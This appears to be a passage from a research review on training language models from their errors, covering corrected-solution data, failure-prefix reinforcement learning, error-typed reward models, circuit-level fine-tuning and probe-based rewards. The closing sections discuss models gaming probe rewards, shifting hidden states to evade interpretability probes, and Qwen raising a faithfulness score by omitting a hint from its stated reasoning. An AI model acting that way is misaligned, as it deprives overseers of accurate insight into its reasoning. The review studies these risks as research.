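An example based on the divisibility problem might contain the counts of 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, the false claim that the numbers divisible by both are the multiples of 24, a correction giving the least common multiple as 12, and the remaining steps to the answer, 33. The student learns from 88,900 such examples by supervised fine-tuning. It is essential to cut the wrong solution off at the first mistake. When the researchers left the whole wrong solution in, accuracy on MATH fell from 38.3% to 22.8%, presumably because the student also learned to write long stretches of bad reasoning.

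The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B after training on different data, in percent.

| Training data | Examples | GSM8K | MATH | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | 14,970 | 65.5 | 19.3 | 49.1 |
| Correct solutions by GPT-4o | 88,620 | 72.1 | 31.8 | 58.3 |
| Corrections of the student's own errors only | about 90,000 | 74.3 | 32.1 | 58.6 |
| Full LEMMA data | 88,900 | 79.2 | 38.3 | 62.4 |

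GPT-4o's correct solutions are a reasonable matched control, since they come from the same teacher and are similar in number and length. LEMMA scores 4.1 points higher on average than training on those solutions. But training on corrections of the student's real errors works only slightly better than training on error-free solutions, so nearly all the benefit comes from the errors GPT-4o invented. Pan and colleagues think the invented errors help because they are more varied.

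This comparison removes the invented errors altogether, so it can't show whether they need to match the student's own mix of error types. A better control would keep the same number of invented errors but choose their types at random. Matching the mix to a particular student probably matters little, because Pan and colleagues found similar mixes in all four models they examined.

The LEMMA paper also counts errors of each type after training. LEMMA made every type rarer on both GSM8K and MATH, while fine-tuning on the original solutions made some types more common, including the use of formulas where they don't apply. This is weak evidence that LEMMA fixes particular types of error. The LEMMA model got 61.7% of MATH problems wrong, compared with 80.7% for the model trained on the original solutions. That is nearly a quarter fewer errors overall, so most types would have become rarer even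 without targeting. The original data also contained only a sixth as many examples as LEMMA's. Comparing LEMMA with the model trained on GPT-4o's correct solutions would have been a fairer test, but the counts would still depend on one model's labels, because GPT-4o assigned the error types.

The researchers raised accuracy further by adding a much simpler diagnosis. They measured how often the student failed each problem and made the number of examples proportional to the failure rate, up to 20 per problem. With 90,700 examples, accuracy rose from 79.2% to 83.1% on GSM8K and from 38.3% to 44.8% on MATH. DART-Math, which also includes more examples for harder problems but uses only correct solutions, reached 81.7% and 42.6% with the same number of examples. Its solutions come from a different teacher, so training on errors may not explain the remaining gap.

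Some of the model's published outputs suggest that it learned the wording of a correction but sometimes uses it when it has not found an error. In one, it correctly works out the cost of three kinds of pastry, then wrongly writes that it made a mistake in the previous step. In another, it gives the area of a triangle as 25√2, then 50, and finally 25, which is correct.

### Stubborn, inconsistent and sporadic errors

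Another way to classify a failure is to compare the answers from several attempts at the same problem. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation*, sampled five attempts per problem and calculated two numbers:

- error rate = wrong attempts / all attempts
- consistency = attempts that give the most common wrong answer / wrong attempts

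A problem is "stubborn" if its error rate is at least 0.6 and its consistency is at least 0.8. It is "inconsistent" if its error rate is at least 0.6 but its consistency is below 0.8, and "sporadic" if its error rate is above 0 and below 0.6. Here are some invented results for the divisibility problem, whose correct answer is 33.

| Five answers | Error rate | Consistency | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
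| 37, 37, 33, 37, 37 | 0.8 | 4/4 = 1 | Stubborn |
| 37, 41, 33, 29, 37 | 0.8 | 2/4 = 0.5 | Inconsistent |
| 33, 37, 33, 33, 41 | 0.4 | 1/2 = 0.5 | Sporadic |

With only five attempts, some labels depend largely on chance. A problem that the model fails half the time has a 47% chance of being labeled sporadic and a 50% chance of falling into one of the other two categories.

The teacher, DeepSeek-V3.2, then receives the problem, the right answer and one wrong attempt, and writes five corrections. The instructions it receives depend on the problem's category. For a stubborn problem, it must address the misconception in different ways, such as fixing the error directly or using another method. For an inconsistent one, it supplies a structured plan. For a sporadic one, it keeps as much of the student's work as possible and changes only the error.

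The last stage picks the correction that the student could most easily have written itself. If c₁ to cₙ are the tokens in the first eight sentences after the point of error, a correction's score is

(1/n) × Σ log P(cᵢ | problem, correct steps kept from the attempt, c₁ … cᵢ₋₁)

where P is the probability the student gives to each token. The method, called FPRT, scores only the start of the correction because that is where the student is least likely to follow. On average, the log-probability fell from about −0.85 to −3.5 at the point of error, then recovered within roughly 25 tokens.

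In most training examples, the student sees the problem and the wrong attempt, and learns to write the correction. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. For a given student, every row uses the same problems, except possibly a few that the teacher failed to correct.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's solution, written without seeing the attempt | 75.9% | 78.1% |
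| Corrections matched to the category, one chosen at random | 76.6% | 79.0% |
| Corrections matched to the category, best-scoring one chosen | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| One instruction for every category, best-scoring correction chosen | 72.9% | – |

Zhu, Wang and Shen credit the categories with most of the gain, because accuracy drops by 6.1 points without them. But that comparison uses essentially the sporadic-error instruction for every problem, so it asks for a minimal repair even when the student's whole approach is wrong. The result is 3 points worse than using ordinary teacher solutions. The drop shows that requesting minimal repairs for every problem works badly. To test the categories, the researchers could have shuffled the three instructions among the problems, or asked for a structured plan every time.

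The ordinary teacher solutions are a better baseline. Corrections matched to the category but otherwise chosen at random beat them by 0.7 points for Llama and 0.9 for DeepSeek-Math, and choosing by score adds another 2.4 and 1.0 points. The smaller gains could be noise, since the average varied by 0.3 to 0.4 points (one standard deviation) across three runs on a larger version of the data. So on Llama, most of the improvement over ordinary solutions comes from choosing corrections that suit the student, and the scoring formula does not use the category. Category matching and scoring may still depend on each other, because scoring added only 0.5 points when every correction was a minimal repair.

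Knowing which problems the student fails was useful by itself. Llama failed at least once on only about 63,000 of the pool's 395,000 questions. Training on teacher solutions to those questions gave 75.9%, compared with 73.8% for training on existing solutions to the whole pool. Some of that gain may come from the better teacher.

The exact location of the error also seems to matter little. In a check of 50 attempts, the teacher had correctly located the first error in 44. When the researchers moved the boundary by one step on 12% of the questions, chose the best corrections again and retrained DeepSeek-Math, accuracy fell only from 80.0% to 79.7%.

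When trained on datasets of similar size, Llama averages 79.7% with FPRT's data and 77.3% with LEMMA's, but on MATH it scores 46.2% with FPRT's and 48.8% with LEMMA's. The improvement doesn't seem to come mainly from models catching their own mistakes. In a sample of 1,500 test solutions, Llama explicitly revised an earlier step in 9.5%, and 33.1% of those were right, compared with 81.9% of the rest. Harder problems probably prompt more revisions, which would explain some of that difference.

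### Starting practice inside a failed attempt

LEMMA and FPRT both need a stronger model to write the corrections. With reinforcement learning, a model can try to recover from a failed attempt on its own. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* applies this approach to problems that a model already solves on nearly every attempt, which provide little training signal for GRPO.

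The researchers sampled 128 attempts at each of MATH's 7,500 training questions with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The model got 2,455 questions right every time. It got another 2,147 right in 121 to 127 attempts, and these became the training set. For each of them, the researchers took one failed attempt and cut it off at 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its length. They estimated the continuation value at each cut and kept the prefix whose value was closest to 50%. For example, if continuations succeeded 90% of the time after a tenth of the attempt, 55% after half and 15% after four fifths, they would keep the first half. New attempts then started from the end of that prefix, and the reward depended only on the final answer.

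The 50% target comes from the way GRPO calculates advantages. If a share p of a group's attempts succeeds, the average size of an advantage, ignoring its sign, is

2 × √(p(1 − p))

A typical attempt has about twice as much influence on the model when 8 of 16 attempts succeed as when 15 do (1 compared with 0.48).

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, from MATH to the harder HMMT competition, with 32 attempts per question.

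| Training questions | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| All 7,500 MATH questions | 40.9% |
| 2,147 nearly mastered questions, from the beginning | 40.7% |
| 2,147 nearly mastered questions, from the prefix closest to 50% | 44.5% |
| 2,147 nearly mastered questions, from halfway through a failed attempt | 44.3% |
| 2,147 new questions that the model solves about half the time | 44.0% |

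The third and fourth rows differ only in the starting point, so comparing them shows clearly that failed attempts can make old problems useful for training again. But new questions of medium difficulty work almost as well, so restoring the difficulty probably explains most of the gain in accuracy. A developer who can easily find such questions may not need the method. It would be more useful for a model that can already solve nearly all the available problems.

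The location of the failure mattered little here too. Cutting every failed attempt in half, without measuring where it became hard to recover, lowered the score by only 0.2 points. Aiming for a success rate of 25% instead of 50% gave a score of 44.2%, and aiming for 75% gave 43.9%. None of the versions used error categories.

Finding the failures takes the most compute, since it requires 128 attempts at each of 7,500 questions, or 960,000 in total. The prefixes also go out of date as the model improves. Training longer on the first set never raised accuracy above 44.5%, but rebuilding the set from the improved model's failures raised it to 45.0%.

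### Recovering from a bad start

Unlike training on medium-difficulty questions, training from failed prefixes might teach a model how to recover from a mistake. To test this, the researchers took the 131 benchmark questions on which every model they compared had both a correct and an incorrect attempt. They gave each model the first part of one of its own wrong attempts and had it continue 32 times, then did the same with a correct attempt. The table shows the success rates when the prefix was 30% of the attempt.

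| Model | No prefix | Wrong attempt's prefix | Correct attempt's prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained on nearly mastered questions from the beginning | 51.9% | 38.8% | 68.4% |
| Trained on new medium-difficulty questions | 53.1% | 36.2% | 72.2% |
| Trained from prefixes closest to 50% | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Trained from halfway through failed attempts | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

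The models trained on failed prefixes recover much better from a bad start but benefit less from a good one. Compared with the model trained on medium-difficulty questions, the one trained from prefixes closest to 50% does 10.7 points better after a wrong start and 6.7 points worse after a correct one. The researchers call this trade-off mild, but it is not obviously so, since the loss is more than half the size of the gain.

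The start of an attempt matters less to these models, whether it is good or bad. The gap between good and bad prefixes is 36.0 points for the model trained on medium-difficulty questions and 18.6 for the model trained from prefixes closest to 50%. If the models had become better at recognising mistakes, they should have kept the benefit of a good start. The training may instead have encouraged a general tendency to reconsider earlier work, because every prefix in it came from a failed attempt. Mixing in prefixes from correct attempts might teach the model to distinguish good prefixes from bad ones.

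The test could also overstate a model's ability to recover, because each model continued its own wrong attempts. If training shifted a model's mistakes to later in the trace, the first 30% would do less harm even if the model were no better at recovering.

### Calculation errors and reasoning errors

The type of error in the prefix could also affect what a model learns. *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?* (Amjith, Dusad and colleagues, 2025) compares calculation errors, such as a dropped term or a wrong sign, with reasoning errors, such as a misapplied rule. For each problem, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write a first step containing one subtle error. In one example, the step gives each angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees instead of 180(n − 2)/n.

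They then trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 500 competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The control used the same problems and settings without the flawed steps. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each model solved, first without a flawed first step and then with one.

| Flawed steps in training | Ordinary test | Test with a flawed first step |
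|---|---|---|
| No training | 31 | 20 |
| None | 41 | 19 |
| Calculation errors | 37 | 21 |
| Reasoning errors | 38 | 23 |
| Both | 41 | 24 |

Training on reasoning errors improves recovery more than training on calculation errors, and a mixture helps most without lowering ordinary accuracy, as one would expect if the type of error mattered. But the two types differ by only two problems out of 100, and each score in the last column has a standard error of about 4 points. Reliably detecting a real difference between 21% and 23% would take nearly 7,000 test problems per model, and detecting even the 5-point advantage of mixed errors over clean training would take about 1,000. Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that the error bars overlap too much for a firm conclusion about training on flawed steps.

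Training also lasted only 150 steps. It sampled just two attempts per problem, so the model learned from a problem only when exactly one attempt succeeded, which happens 32% of the time at a success rate of 20%. GPT-4o-mini wrote the errors, so they may differ from the ones Qwen makes.

### Predicting the error type before scoring a step

A reward model that scores individual steps can apply a diagnosis to each new attempt, without a prepared set of errors. Most such models produce a single score, which has to reflect both whether the step is wrong and whether it makes progress. Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, built a model called PathFinder-PRM that first predicts what kind of error the step contains. ("PRM" stands for process reward model, the usual name for a model that scores steps.)

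PathFinder-PRM processes each step twice. On the first pass, it makes two separate yes-or-no predictions:

- whether the step contains a mathematical error, such as bad arithmetic or a misapplied formula
- whether the step contains a consistency error, meaning that it contradicts the question or an earlier step

On the second pass, the reward model receives those two labels along with the problem and the steps so far, and predicts whether the step is correct and useful. The probability it assigns to "yes" is the reward. It should predict a mathematical error for the claim that the common multiples of 4 and 6 are the multiples of 24, and a consistency error for Llama's answer of 157 eggs to a question that requires at least 200.

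The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on about 400,000 solutions. Most came from a dataset that OpenAI released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, in which people had judged whether each step was correct. A 32-billion-parameter language model then assigned error types to the wrong steps.

Two other versions allow a direct test of the error categories. One predicts only whether the step contains any error before scoring it, and the other scores the step without predicting errors first. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, and PRMBench tests whether it can detect subtler faults. In guided search, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct proposes eight possible next steps, PathFinder-PRM picks the one with the highest reward, and the process repeats until the solution is finished.

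| Version | ProcessBench | PRMBench | Guided search, average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 67.6 | 64.9 | 45.5% |
| One error label, then score | 67.0 | 67.3 | 45.4% |
| Two error types, then score | 69.5 | 67.7 | 48.3% |

This is a better test of error categories than anything in LEMMA or FPRT, because the second and third versions differ only in whether the error label includes a type. Including types adds 2.5 points on ProcessBench but only 0.4 on PRMBench, where most of the improvement comes from asking about errors at all before giving a score.

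The gain of 2.9 points in guided search depends entirely on six problems. With error types, the search solved two more of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME and four more of the 40 from the 2023 AMC. These six problems have a large effect because the average gives equal weight to benchmarks of very different sizes. On the other four benchmarks, the versions with and without types both average about 51.7%, and the version that only gives a score averages 52.0%.

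Pala and colleagues also report that PathFinder-PRM guides the search better than the strongest earlier reward model, averaging 48.3% against 46.8% across six benchmarks. The gap may be due to a difference in testing. On one benchmark, College MATH, all of their own versions score between 53.5% and 55%, while all the earlier models, whose results they took from another paper, score between 35% and 41%. Without College MATH, the earlier model leads by 48.3% to 46.9%.

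### From scoring steps to training on the scores

Nobody has yet trained a problem-solving model on PathFinder-PRM's rewards, and a reward model that is good at finding errors may still be a poor guide for training. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) tested a reward model for both finding errors and guiding training, though theirs does not classify errors by type. It learns to distinguish expert solutions, and attempts that reach the same answer, from attempts that reach other answers and expert solutions that the researchers deliberately corrupted.

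They compared rewards for every token, for every 15th token, and for the last token only. To test whether per-token rewards could locate errors, they changed one number or operator in correct solutions to GSM8K problems and looked for the largest drop in reward. The drop was within one token of the change in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 12% by chance. The reward model's training data included corrupted solutions, so natural errors might be harder to find.

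For training, the least detailed reward usually worked best. Fanconi and colleagues tested three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and on medical and general science questions. Rewarding only the last token gave the highest accuracy of the three options in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, it gave 85.8%, compared with 38.4% for a reward on every token and 70.1% for supervised fine-tuning on the expert solutions. The researchers attribute the detailed reward's poor results to the reward model's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the training signal noisy.

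The experiment didn't use the locations of errors in training, so it doesn't show whether knowing them would help. The researchers averaged the rewards over each attempt and, as in ordinary GRPO, gave every token in an attempt the same advantage, even when the reward model had located the mistake.

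## Using interpretability to choose which weights to update and what to reward

The training methods described so far diagnose errors from what a model writes, and they can change any of its weights. Some researchers instead diagnose errors from the model's internal activity. Steering uses this kind of diagnosis only while the model runs, but training on it makes the change permanent. Researchers can find the components behind an error and update only those, or they can turn a signal from the hidden states into a reward.

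Both approaches have improved models. But updating all components worked just as well in the only direct test of whether choosing among them raises accuracy. Rewards based on internal signals have changed behaviour as intended in some cases, although it is hard to rule out that part of the improvement is a measurement artefact.

### Strengthening the components that favour the right token

A circuit is a set of model components that together perform a task. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) try to find the circuit behind a model's correct solutions and strengthen it. They used four chat models of 2 to 13 billion parameters on GSM-Symbolic, which contains 50 versions of each of 100 school word problems, generated from templates. Their method has three steps.

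1. *Find the decisive token.* The researchers collect a right and a wrong solution to the same problem. The model writes one by always choosing its most probable token and the other by sampling. They then give the model longer and longer beginnings of the sampled solution and let it finish each one with its most probable tokens. The decisive token is the first one that changes whether the answer is right. In a problem about 67 pupils, the model correctly works out the numbers of girls and boys and writes "6 girls were absent, but". It gets the answer right if the next word is "the" and wrong if it is "no".

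2. *Find the components that favour the right token.* The candidates are the neurons in the feed-forward blocks and the query, key and value parts of the attention heads, which control where a head looks and what it copies. Each component has a mask value m between 0 and 1, which changes its output from h to (1 + m)h, so a value of 1 doubles it. With the model's weights frozen, training adjusts the mask values to minimise

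   −(score of the right token − score of the wrong token) + λ × (sum of the mask values)

   where the penalty λ pushes most of them to zero.

3. *Update only those components.* At most 50 training steps then raise the right token's score relative to the wrong one's.

The table gives accuracy on 2,000 test problems, in percent. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that uses few computing resources. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them.

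| | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.1 | 80.7 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| Selected components updated | 52.5 | 88.1 | 79.4 | 78.6 |
| All components updated | 53.2 | 87.5 | 80.6 | 78.4 |
| LoRA on ordinary training problems | 57.9 | 85.0 | 74.6 | 79.7 |
| Share of components selected | 1.59% | 0.17% | 0.25% | 0.44% |

The second and third rows use the same tokens and training objective, so comparing them isolates the effect of selecting components. That effect is almost zero, since the average gain is 7.2 points with selection and 7.5 without it. Prakash and colleagues didn't try a random set of components of equal size, so we also don't know whether a small update has to use these particular components.

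Updating only the selected components didn't protect the models' other abilities either. Scores on two parts of the general knowledge test MMLU and on two other question-answering benchmarks changed by between −0.6 and +2.0 points whether or not the researchers restricted the update. Restricting it did give some protection when they located the decisive token less carefully. In that case, Gemma-2-9B lost 4.0 points on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA when they updated everything, compared with 0.4 points when they updated only the selected components.

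Finding the right token mattered more. When the researchers used the first token where the two solutions differ, which may be a comma in one and a full stop in the other, the average gain fell to 3.2 points with selection and 4.8 without. The exact location of the error hardly mattered in FPRT and failure-prefix training, probably because those methods train on a long continuation, while this one trains on a single token, so a badly chosen token wastes the whole example.

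The comparison with LoRA is inconclusive. LoRA did better on two models and worse on the other two, with an average gain of 6.8 points. It was very sensitive to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Gemma-2-9B scored 85.0% at the best rate tested and 66.8% at the next higher rate, so a finer search of learning rates might have produced a stronger LoRA baseline.

The circuits are also less sparse than the percentages suggest, because each part of an attention head contains far more weights than a neuron does. Gemma-2-9B's circuit includes an average of 666 query, key and value parts, with about 918,000 weights each. Together, these parts contain about 611 million of the model's 9.2 billion weights, or nearly 7%. Gemma-2-2B's circuit includes 180 of the model's 208 query parts.

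The test problems come from the same 100 templates as the training problems, with different names and numbers, so the gains may not extend to other kinds of problem. Each template has 20 test versions, so the researchers could have measured reliability by counting how often a model solved all 20, but they report only average accuracy.

### Tuning the components linked to errors

*RESCUE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks for components that contribute to wrong answers in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly on GSM8K. A stronger model first corrects each wrong solution, changing as little as possible. *RESCUE* then freezes the weights and trains a mask that selects which rows of the feed-forward weight matrices to switch off, to make the corrected solutions more probable while preserving the solutions that were already right.

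Reinforcement learning refines the mask. The masked model attempts each problem four times, and the reward depends on the final answer and on another model's rating of the reasoning. RESCUE then switches rows back on wherever this does no harm. The rows that remain off form the error circuit, which is about 1.4% to 1.5% of the candidate rows when the errors are of mixed types. Finally, the researchers restore these rows and train only them on the corrected solutions.

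The table gives scores in percent. "Other abilities" is an average over eight benchmarks, most of them unrelated to mathematics.

| | Qwen3-8B: GSM8K | Qwen3-8B: other abilities | Llama-3.1-8B: GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B: other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 66.6 | 73 | 62.4 |
| Circuit switched off, no training | 84 | – | 76 | – |
| LoRA on the same errors | 88 | 66.8 | 50 | 56.6 |
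| Circuit found without reinforcement learning, then trained | 87 | 65.0 | 73 | 60.0 |
| RESCUE | 91 | 66.6 | 77 | 61.3 |

On Qwen, RESCUE scores 3 points higher than LoRA on GSM8K, with one run of each. Its 27-point lead on Llama is weak evidence that RESCUE is better, because LoRA clearly damaged the model. A weaker LoRA update would have been a fairer comparison.

Liu and colleagues tested random circuits by switching them off, but didn't train them. For two kinds of error in each model, they drew ten random sets with the same number of rows and put them through the same mask training. The model then solved between 0% and 13.5% of the problems on average, compared with 90% to 95% for the circuits RESCUE had found. This is good evidence that the chosen rows affect those errors, but it doesn't show that they are the best rows to train. Switching a row off sets its output to zero, while training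 can change its weights in many ways, so random rows could fail this test and still work well when trained.

The largest reported gains should also be read with caution. Llama's accuracy on a set of maths problems it had previously got wrong rose from 6.0% to 75.5%, but this figure combines training and test examples. Three quarters of the set was training data, so a model that memorised those answers and got every other problem wrong would score 75%. On a similar set of medical questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 0% to 81%, but its accuracy on the full medical benchmark, MedMCQA, stayed at 59%.

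Much of what the method locates seems to depend on how the problems are worded, at least for Qwen. For each model, the researchers built five sets of 100 problems, each set sharing one kind of error, and found a separate circuit for each set. Switching off these circuits raised Qwen's average accuracy to 89% on the original problems, but only from 10% to 25% on reworded versions with the same numbers and answers. The effect transferred much better in Llama, whose accuracy rose to 94% on the original problems and from 29% to 75% on the reworded ones.

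Damage from repairs can also accumulate. After five repairs in a row, Llama still solved most of the problems from the earlier repairs, but its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, had fallen from 48% to 42%.

Improving reasoning may require changes to more than a few components. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied how the feed-forward blocks of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model changed when it learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. They approximated the change with sparse features and had a judge model classify a sample of them. Only 8.6% of the sampled features were specific to reasoning, while 37% concerned technical subjects and 48% general language.

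Hu and colleagues also traced hesitation words such as "wait" to 2.4% of the features. Removing these features from their approximation of the model more than halved the length of its responses, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Components can therefore clearly affect how reasoning looks while contributing little to the answer, and such components are poor targets for training.

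### Using probes to reward corrections

A probe can supply a reward where no program can check the answer, and it takes much less compute than having a large model check every claim. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to hallucinations, meaning false claims that a model presents as fact. Prasad, Watts and their colleagues all work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

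They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own long answers about subjects such as biology, law and history. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first labelled claims as supported or not. The researchers then trained probes on Gemma's hidden states to predict such labels:

1. One probe finds the words that make up a factual claim, and another estimates whether the claim is false.
2. If the second probe raises an alarm, Gemma decides in a separate conversation whether to keep the claim, retract it or correct it, and writes a response.
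3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The reward is this score multiplied by Gemma's own ratings of whether the response is readable and on topic.
4. Reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded responses more probable.

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but only 10 points of that came directly from better weights, as measured by running the trained model without the probes or any corrections. Another 35 points came from inserting the corrections into the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more careful. The remaining 13 points came from corrections that fixed or withdrew a false claim. The untrained model hallucinated roughly 30% less when it had the same alarms and its own corrections were inserted.

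Cost is the strongest argument for the method. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, and Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000. The probes were also better than Gemma's written ratings at choosing among Gemma's corrections. With 256 candidates for each false claim, choosing by probe resolved nearly 15 percentage points more of the claims. That comparison didn't involve training, so it isn't a controlled test of the probes as a reward.

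The probes still miss many errors. The probe that classifies claims had an AUROC of 0.94 on separate test data, but in use the alarms caught only 56% of false claims when corrections went into the text. The training also focused more on facts than on reasoning, and the model's scores on mathematics benchmarks hardly changed.

Other researchers have taken rewards from hidden states in different ways. *Right Makes Might* (2026) rewards correct attempts at a problem for having similar hidden states at a chosen position. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, subtract an internal score from the reward to stop a model learning something unwanted:

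new reward = original reward − λ × internal score for the unwanted trait

In a test on Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the training examples. This correction substantially reduced the traits, but so did a simpler method. It adds an instruction to show the trait to the prompt during training and removes it afterward, so that the model doesn't learn the trait as a general habit. Several of the researchers also worked on *Features as Rewards*.

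### Measuring the gap between written and internal reasoning

A wrong diagnosis is more likely if the trace doesn't describe what the model computed. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap and then trains models to close it. Its score, CoT-Interpretability Alignment (CIA), compares two yes-or-no labels for each response: whether the trace shows a particular strategy, and whether an interpretability tool, usually a probe, indicates that the model used it.

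Let a be the number of responses where both labels are yes, b the number where both are no, and d the number where they differ. Then

CIA = ½ × [2a / (2a + d) + 2b / (2b + d)]

For Qwen3-8B on two-digit multiplication, both labels were yes for 58.4% of responses and both were no for 10.2%, while 31.5% differed. The two fractions are 0.788 and 0.393, so CIA is 0.590. CIA is lower than the labels' overall agreement of almost 69% because it gives the rare cases where the model doesn't use the strategy as much weight as the cases where it does.

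The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B-it on three tasks. Before training, the scores ranged from 0.448 to 0.759.

| Task | Strategy | CIA before training |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with two steps | Identify the intermediate person or thing first | 0.448–0.511 |
| Multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint | Rely on the hint | 0.574–0.595 |
| Two-digit multiplication | Add the two partial products in the trace | 0.587–0.759 |

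The multiplication task shows most clearly what a gap means. To calculate 39 × 44, a model writes 156 and 1,560 and adds them to get 1,716. The researchers change one of these partial products, for example from 156 to 159, and let the model continue. If it now writes 1,719, it was using the numbers in the trace. If it still writes 1,716, it probably recalled the answer instead of calculating it from the trace. The probe learns to predict the result of this test from the hidden states just before the sum.

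With misleading hints, Llama and Gemma mentioned the hint in only 23% to 29% of the cases where probing showed that it had driven the answer. More accurate models didn't always have smaller gaps, though the evidence for this is only one pair of models on one task. Qwen3-14B was more accurate at multiplication than Qwen3-8B (80.5% compared with 76.3%) but had a lower CIA (0.524 compared with 0.590), because it recalled more answers directly.

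### Training models to close the gap

Hong and colleagues trained each model in three ways: rejection sampling, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and GRPO. In rejection sampling, the model writes many responses, and fine-tuning uses only those where the two labels match, even if the answer is wrong. DPO trains on pairs of responses and makes the one with the higher reward more probable. For DPO and GRPO, the reward was 1 for a correct answer plus 1 if the labels matched.

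CIA rose in 26 of the 27 combinations of model, task and method. The best method for each model and task raised it by between 0.088 and 0.241, while GRPO usually raised it least. Accuracy never fell by more than 1.5 percentage points on the factual questions and the hint task. Accuracy on multiplication rose, in the best case from 62.9% to 81.4% for Gemma.

The researchers also ran DPO with each part of the reward alone. Rewarding only correct answers left CIA about the same or lowered it, so ordinary training doesn't close the gap by itself. Rewarding only matching labels raised CIA but lowered accuracy on the factual questions and the hint task. On multiplication, it raised both CIA and accuracy. The multiplication result is one of the few cases where a reward based on an internal diagnosis improved accuracy without directly rewarding correct answers.

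The improvement reflects a different kind of change in each task. On multiplication, the largest change for Qwen, in 7.6% of responses, was that it began to use the partial products it had written, so training had changed how it reasoned. On the factual questions, the largest change, in 21.0% of responses, was that Qwen stopped writing intermediate steps that the probe couldn't find. The probe's reading stayed the same, so training had changed only what Qwen wrote.

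Qwen's reports also changed on the hint task. The most common change, in 8.2% of responses, was that it stopped mentioning a hint that hadn't influenced its answer. The judge model counts any sign that Qwen noticed the hint as a mention, even "Your initial thought of (D) is incorrect". A trace that considers the hint and rejects it is therefore scored as a mismatch, so Qwen can raise its score by leaving the hint out, which gives the reader less information.

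Gains on one of these two tasks transferred to the other, raising CIA by 0.09 to 0.17, but almost none transferred to or from multiplication. Learning to report differently apparently doesn't teach a model to follow its written steps.

### When training changes what the probe reads

Training on any reward taken from hidden states may raise the probe's score without changing the model's behaviour. The model could shift its hidden states in the direction that raises the score, and if later layers ignore the shift, its output would stay the same. The reward would then be useless, and the developer could no longer rely on the probe to detect the problem.

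Ordinary reward hacking is also possible, because the model can learn a style of correction that the probe scores highly without learning to be right. Even a stable probe may measure the wrong thing. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an example from research on deception. If a model answers truthfully in all of a probe's training examples, the probe can't distinguish the true answer from the answer that the prompt asked for. When a later prompt asks for a lie, the probe's ranking reverses, even if the model still holds the information. The paper also cites a probe that did much worse than chance after reinforcement learning, even though the probe had never been used as a reward.

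The evidence on how often training corrupts a probe is mixed but fairly encouraging. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites one study in which a probe fitted before training stayed largely reliable even when its score was used in training, as long as no gradient passed through the probe. A gradient would specify exactly how to alter the model's hidden states, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning supplies only a score. The paper also cites a study in which GRPO rotated the direction a probe needs to read, so a probe could still become outdated without retraining.

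Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The trained model writes a correction, the frozen copy processes it, and the probes score the copy's hidden states. Changes to the trained model's own hidden states therefore can't raise the reward unless they also change its text. When the researchers later ran the probes on the trained model itself, the probes selected equally good corrections, so the hidden states had not drifted far enough to matter.

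Even with the frozen copy, the model could still find text that fools the probes. The best evidence that this didn't happen is that the share of successful corrections, as judged by Gemini, rose along with the reward during training. But Gemini also supplied the labels for the probes, so a correction that exploits Gemini's mistakes would look like a success on both measures. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand and accept that the model might learn to evade the probes with more training.

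Hong and colleagues measured CIA again with tools they had not used for the reward. For the factual questions, they used the Tuned Lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction at each layer. For the hints, they checked whether the hint had changed the model's answer. For multiplication, they measured whether the model attended to the partial products when it wrote the sum. The table gives the average gain in CIA over the three models and three training methods.

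| Task | Gain measured by the probe | Gain measured by the second tool |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.107 | 0.060 |
| Misleading hints | 0.075 | 0.068 |
| Multiplication | 0.056 | 0.061 |

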